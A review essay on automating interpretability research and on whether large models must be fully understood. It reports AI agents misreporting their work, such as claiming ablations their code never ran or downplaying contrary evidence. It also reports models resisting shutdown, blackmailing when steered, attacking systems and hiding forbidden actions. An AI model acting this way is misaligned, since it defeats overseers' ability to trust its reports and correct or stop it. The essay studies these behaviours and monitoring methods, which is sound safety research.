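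The model may also have memorised the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the attention heads by number and gave their roles. Yet during the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original terms, and made mistakes. Researchers therefore can't rule out memorisation just because an agent's answers are imperfect and in its own words.

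A model that doesn't remember a published result can still guess it. Claude came up with something close to the published algorithm for the box task without running an experiment. Grading answers by whether they match the published ones makes guessing even easier. For example, the year-range circuit has only two published groups, so a judge that picked one at random would be right half the time.

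To separate memory from reasoning, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results of the Mary and John experiments:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If a head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary" and the shuffled figure for that word is 10%, the system sees 45% when α = 0.5. Accuracy hardly fell at lower noise levels but dropped substantially once α passed 0.7, which shows that both systems used the evidence. The small effect of lower noise is harder to interpret. The systems could have filled the gaps from memory, or they could have seen the pattern through the noise, since "Mary" may still stand out clearly at 45%.

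### Swapping components that do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed over 40 examples, and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

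A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. Let *a* be a head's average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average score over all the heads in each circuit. For the two AI systems, it also averages over repeated runs.

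| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Which box holds which object | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task but did worse than the human groupings on most of them, most clearly on the boxes. In four of the five circuits, runs with better scores also tended to agree more with the published groups, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship. Because results varied a lot from run to run, the test may be most useful for picking the best of several runs when no answer key exists.

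The test scores only how an agent groups heads, so an agent that put all the name movers together but called them "punctuation heads" would get the same score. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output will also change little, even if they do different jobs. But two heads in different layers may do the same job on differently encoded inputs, and then neither can replace the other. The test covers only attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

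### Agents that skip the test or misread it

Khan and colleagues tested their agent, HyVE, on 84 of the small InterpBench transformers, whose circuits came from short programs. They left out the Mary and John models because an agent might recall the answer instead of working it out. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it, and must then test the proposal by intervening on the model. Depending on the language model it used, HyVE assigned up to 79% of components to the correct category out of five and correctly described the task of up to 83% of the circuits.

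The three commercial models Khan and colleagues tried were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. Nearly every hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2, but only 52% of its code ran without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran 93% of the time, but its test designs scored only 1.24.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, running on the same Sonnet model, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it intervened on the model it was analyzing in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. The two systems would score equally if judged only on their final answers, even though Claude Code often hadn't done the experiment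 that would justify its answer.

Skipping this step matters more on an ordinary model. In a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, some components look important in logit-lens readings but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. When HyVE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, human raters judged its descriptions correct for eight of the ten components. When it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, they judged one correct and seven wrong, often because the agent had treated logit-lens readings as evidence that a component had a causal effect.

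Newer models still make this kind of mistake. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings, among the 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The agents wrote their own test texts, saw which features fired, and submitted one feature per concept. Tan and colleagues compared these with features experts had selected. They scored how prominent each feature was relative to the expert's choice on texts about the concept, how well it separated those texts from others, and how much steering with it brought the concept into the model's answers.

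| Source of the features | Prominence | Separation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |

The agents could design good tests, but they didn't always act on the results. Opus 5 found a feature that fired on sentences about cats, tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and rejected it when it fired on those too. On another task, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a "Portuguese" feature that had fired at 3.81 on the Portuguese sentence and 4.50 on the English. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that fired strongly on a medical history with no symptoms in it. It dismissed that response as negligible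 in its report, so a person who read only the report would have missed the error.

The gap between agents and experts depends partly on the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the texts perfectly and scored slightly higher than the expert's on steering (88.8 against 85.0). Its average score was still lower (64.2 against 95.0) because it fires more weakly. The experts' features also came from a public collection and from earlier curation. Nobody timed people on the same search, so the study does not show how many hours an agent would save.

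### Turning activations into sentences

Other tools translate activations directly into text, without running experiments. An activation oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains some of that model's activations and a question about them, and it answers in words. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, if a conversation's instructions state that the user is a nurse, they can record the model's activations, ask the oracle for the user's job, and correct any wrong answer. An auditor wants answers that nobody knows yet, so the oracle has to generalise beyond its training.

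An oracle may also share the blind spots of the model it came from. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation better than its own model's. They found the same pattern in 20 models with secret words. An auditor would therefore do better with an oracle made from a clean earlier version of the model, if one exists.

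Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of models that both start as copies of the one under study. A verbaliser reads an activation *h* and writes a short text. A reconstructor reads only that text and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Training rewards texts that lead to a small error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The usual score is the share of variance explained:

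1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 0.7.

At first the verbaliser produced nonsense, because the model it came from had never received its own activations as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Training on reconstruction error alone would also allow a private code that no person could read. The summaries, plus a penalty for drifting from the starting style, keep the output in English.

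NLAs save labour because their output is already a description, whereas an SAE's features still need labels. An NLA can also reveal something the researcher had not thought to ask about. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's explanations suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

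The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually match the text's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims did not fall during training, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. The latter paper proposes Flow-NLA, which models the whole range of activations that would fit a text instead of a single one. Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of made-up details.

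An accurate reconstruction shows that the text helps pick out the activation, but not what the model does with the information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a causal test on a rhyme about a rabbit. The NLA explanation already mentioned "rabbit" before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change succeeded only about half the time.

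People can spot an invented king by checking the text, but they can't directly check whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings varied as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the readings track something related to testing. However, the same pattern would appear if the NLA were only responding to text that looks like a test, regardless of what the model believes.

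Practical tests avoid some of this difficulty. Agents investigating the model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game found the root cause of its behaviour more effectively with an NLA than without one, and some of those with an NLA succeeded without the model's training data. The original game had not separated the contribution of the weights from that of the data, so these successes are useful new evidence that internals can help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs can reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, and catch it silently making something up, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Performance improved when the NLA could read several layers and positions at once. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell with long training, so a developer can't use reconstruction alone to decide when to stop.

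A simpler tool for reading activations may be enough for some purposes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map per layer to turn activations into a list of words. It cannot write a false sentence, but it can produce irrelevant words, so it includes a filter to remove them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the results as preliminary.

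### Has the bottleneck moved to checking?

For simple labels, people can check a sample instead of the whole set. Checking 400 of a million labels at a minute each takes less than seven hours. If 80 of the 400 are wrong, the error rate for the whole set is about 20%, give or take 4 points. People still will not know which of the other labels are wrong, so an auditor must check a particular label before acting on it.

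An agent's report takes longer to check, because someone has to see whether the experiments were run and whether they support the conclusion. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that reported ablations their code had not run. The speaker argues that automation will not advance the field unless evaluation is also at least partly automated, and that researchers do not yet have the tools to check how well the evaluators work.

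Checking an AI's work is much easier when the task produces a number. Anthropic's automated researchers developed methods against ten well-defined alignment failures and beat 28 experienced people, who each had up to eight hours, on the same benchmarks. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) counts auditing games among the tasks that people can hand over even to an AI they don't trust, because a number makes the work easier to check. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

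Models are less reliable on tasks that have no numerical measure of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Four experienced researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was only 53% before the discussion and 68% afterwards among judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores, for which they estimate human agreement at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and almost every model's result was within the range that guessing could produce.

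With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test cannot rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the models used very few tokens, too little for either to form a considered opinion.

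Doing well on general tests of agents does not seem to help much. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the leading models on such tests, yet both scored near chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found a related weakness in model-written proposals. Experts who did not know the source rated these proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. If AI-written analyses share this pattern, a reader who judges them by their polish will accept too many.

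But choosing a research direction is a different skill from checking an experiment. Tan and colleagues' study comes closer to testing how well agents check experiments, because the agents had to interpret their own measurements, and some of them misread clear results. For a more direct test, researchers could plant errors in finished interpretability analyses, such as an ablation that the code never runs or a control that fires more strongly than the target, and count how many a model catches and how many an expert catches in an hour.

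## Whether a model must be understood completely

AI systems may reduce the human effort each explanation takes, but the total effort also depends on how many explanations people need. The argument that people cannot keep up with large models is based on the premise that useful assurance requires explaining much of the model. Some researchers accept this and aim for a nearly complete account. Others think a few well-chosen findings are enough, or doubt that anyone could use a complete account of a large model.

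### The case for looking everywhere

The best-known argument for the ambitious view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He worries that training could produce models that deceive people or seek power. Talking to such a model is an unreliable test, because it could lie. Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would very probably find a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. At the time, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

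A full account of a model's mechanisms could reveal a rare fault without anyone having to trigger it. If a model sabotages one conversation in a million, an auditor who samples conversations at random needs about three million of them for a 95% chance of seeing the sabotage at least once. Most current feature labels would not reveal such a fault, though, because researchers write them from texts that activate the feature. If only a rare trigger activates a feature, researchers have no such texts and would have to work out its role from the weights.

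Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put coverage at 3% or less. At 3% coverage, if a fault depended on a single feature, and every feature were equally likely to have been found, an auditor who checked all 30 million would miss the fault 97% of the time. If the fault involved 100 features, each with an independent 3% chance of having been found, the auditor would have at least one of them 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The coverage an auditor needs therefore depends on how many features a fault involves. This calculation overstates the value of partial coverage, because the features behind a rare fault may all be rare, and so harder to find, and the auditor would still have to recognise any that had been found.

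A complete account may also be too long to read. With ten words for each of a billion concepts, it would run to ten billion words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take one person about 333 working years. Somebody would have to summarise it, and the summary could leave out the rare fault that the complete account was meant to reveal. An AI system could read it all, but the auditors would then depend on that system to find and report the fault.

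Amodei writes that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that every advance makes problems easier to diagnose, so his position is milder than the strictest version of the ambitious view. People need a nearly complete account of a model only if they want to rule out hidden problems rather than just find more of them.

### Solving one problem at a time

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team also points to obstacles that more work may not remove: SAEs still leave a significant reconstruction error, other parts of a model take over when researchers remove one, and models increasingly use tools and act over many steps. The team still regards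 ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several".

Under its new approach, a project starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. The researchers then choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that objectively measures progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. Researchers may also explore without a task, but after about two weeks they should look for one that would confirm their findings.

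The team used this approach to study why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. White-box methods would have taken a lot of resources on such a large model, so they read its reasoning instead. The reasoning seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the prompt stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always allowed it. This took no knowledge of the model's internals. But another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

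The DeepMind team's main example of useful partial understanding is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the "this is a test" direction, computed from a single pair of prompts, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

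The example is weaker evidence for starting from a proxy task, because Google DeepMind says the project began with curiosity. The researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. A higher rate of blackmail would have been a bad target, because they could have reached it by choosing whichever steering direction did the most damage.

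A method can also do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". If 80 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an admission, but only 5 of 100 lies by a later model do, the detector's success rate would fall from 80% to 5%. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal, but nobody can fully check this for models that don't exist yet.

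One commenter on the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs and that part of the field should pursue it. But the team expects too many researchers to choose it anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, makes a different objection, that the pragmatic view judges research on model internals against black-box methods, which don't require the same extra work. Research then survives if it improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The post gives the example of natural-language autoencoders, which may fail both as practical tools and as a way to understand the model. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the statement may be made up.

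The worry about which projects get funded is reasonable, but a proxy task can also measure understanding, as auditing games with planted objectives do. Researchers can also predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving someone, then test the prediction.

The pragmatic view depends more on an assumption about where dangerous behaviour comes from. The DeepMind team thinks networks have some legible structure that shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has made little progress on the tail, and the team is willing to ignore it or limit its effects. That may work for a model that schemes in many situations, since it would probably need a consistent way to represent its goal. It's riskier for a fault triggered by one odd phrase, because the fault could lie entirely in the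 tail.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of how models think at other levels of detail.

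One reason is that what models write is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

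A complete account has also proved difficult, whereas translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic runs monitors built on it in production. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be useful as a second line if they catch cases that the first misses. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs catches 90 of 100 harmful actions, and one that reads activations catches 50 of the same 100. Together they catch about 95 if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 90 if the second monitor misses the same ten as the first.

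The two companies therefore have similar priorities for partly different reasons. The DeepMind team was impressed by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning, while Anthropic's team expects to learn less from it. If written reasoning keeps becoming less informative, researchers who try the simplest method first will more often end up using white-box methods, because the simplest ones will fail. That would support more work on model internals, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone needs a complete account of them.

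It matters that two of the teams that had invested most in the ambitious goal have moved away from it. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarised Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the field's most ambitious vision. The teams' change of direction doesn't prove that the goal is impossible, since a company under pressure to investigate real incidents has good reason to postpone long-term research.

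### The sceptics and the call for foundations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for detailed mechanisms was a mistake from the start. They compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which scientists do not explain particle by particle. A huge network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty and that researchers can read or change directly.

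In practice this is close to the pragmatic view, which also favours probes and steering. The comparison with the weather makes it plausible that nobody will ever write a short account of a whole model, but some behaviours may still have short explanations. Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John sentences, for example, was short and still predicted new mistakes. The sceptics' argument also requires that such successes be too rare, or take too much effort, to matter for safety.

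Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that the field should settle what an explanation is for and how to judge it before developing more methods. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a user study.

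These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70% to 96%. But errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the gap between 77% and 11%. The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used such methods. Nearly a quarter had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were, and 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful.

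One objection is that deep learning succeeded by developing methods first and theory later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had steadily improving predictions as a clear sign of progress, and that explainability has no such sign. However, proxy tasks could provide one, and researchers may need to try several methods before they know which criteria are sensible. The paper also excludes research on internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding, which puts much of the ambitious programme outside its criticism.

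The call for foundations does expose a gap in the debate about completeness, because "nearly complete" has no definite meaning until someone states what the explanation of a model is for. An explanation might cover 99% of a model's performance on ordinary text and still omit everything the model does when someone asks it to attack a computer network.

### Are neurons already readable?

The ambitious view would be much easier to defend if a model's own neurons were understandable, because researchers would not need to train an SAE or worry about what it leaves out. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that neurons are largely understandable. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, started the 2023 OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B,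 Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

A neuron in a model like Qwen3 multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is called a pole. A neuron might be strongly positive on French and strongly negative on legal English, so that it has two jobs, one for each pole. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have one main job in about 81% of neurons. In GPT-2 XL an activation can hardly go below zero, so the distinction between neurons and poles made little difference in 2023.

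The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the rise between them does not measure how much cleaner networks have become. In 2023, a description had to predict a neuron's activations. The new figure depends on a judgement about whether the things a neuron responds to belong together. Three other changes also contribute to the rise.

One neuron responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to unrelated text. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text.

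**Thresholds.** The Titanic neuron also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. When Cammarata considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in small samples were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns against treating any such score as precise.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image model, with an improved design but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. This is good evidence that a network's design affects how easy it is to interpret, but because it comes from an image model, it can't show how much of the difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3 is due to design.

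Much also depends on what counts as a related job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation. The steps make sense afterwards, but someone determined to find a connection could link many unrelated words this way. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in BERT's neurons. Blind raters would need to judge random directions alongside Qwen3's poles to show how much of the 90% is specific to neurons.

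The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on another Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a language model used them to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a text. Even an overly broad description can pass this test, because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

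inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons 23 models need in order to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. Explaining everything behind a single token therefore becomes more work as models grow, even if each neuron is clear. The study does not test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

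A full set of neuron labels could still be far shorter than a set of labels for a billion features. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 imply about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If each pole had a ten-word label, one person could read them all in less than a working year. If Cammarata's estimate also held for this model, about 53,000 to 106,000 poles would remain unexplained, and an auditor looking for a rare fault would worry about those most. The labels also wouldn't explain how the neurons work together.

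Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about the Gospels. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the correct answer, "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so knowing what each neuron does is only part of an explanation.

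*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applies the pragmatic test to neurons. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. Neurons need no extra training or labelled data, so this result is useful even if the estimate of 90% turns out to be too high.

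### Results that would change the answer

An experiment could measure how much coverage auditors need. Researchers would plant faults of varying rarity in a model whose neurons already had labels, then give teams 10%, 50%, 90% or 99% of the labels and the same number of hours. If the teams with 10% of the labels found most of the rare faults, the case for completeness would be much weaker. If only the teams with 99% found them, defenders of the pragmatic view could no longer claim to rule such faults out. Another team with only prompts and probes would show whether the labels helped.

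Researchers could test the pragmatic view by recording which methods do best on today's proxy tasks and trying the same methods, unchanged, on the next generation of models. If the ranking held, the tasks would be a good guide to future problems, but if the best methods dropped to the bottom, the critics would be right that the tasks reward short-term gains. Researchers on the ambitious side could agree to a similar test, in which they use their account of a model to predict its behavior in situations that nobody has tried.

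The sceptics should change their minds if a person with a readable account of a large model could make such predictions more accurately than someone with only probes and prompts. Moshkovitz and colleagues would have less reason to put foundations first if methods developed without agreed definitions kept improving on tasks that users care about. The most useful test of Cammarata's claim would be a blind audit by outside researchers that includes weak activations and random directions. The claim would be much weaker if the poles scored no better than the random directions.
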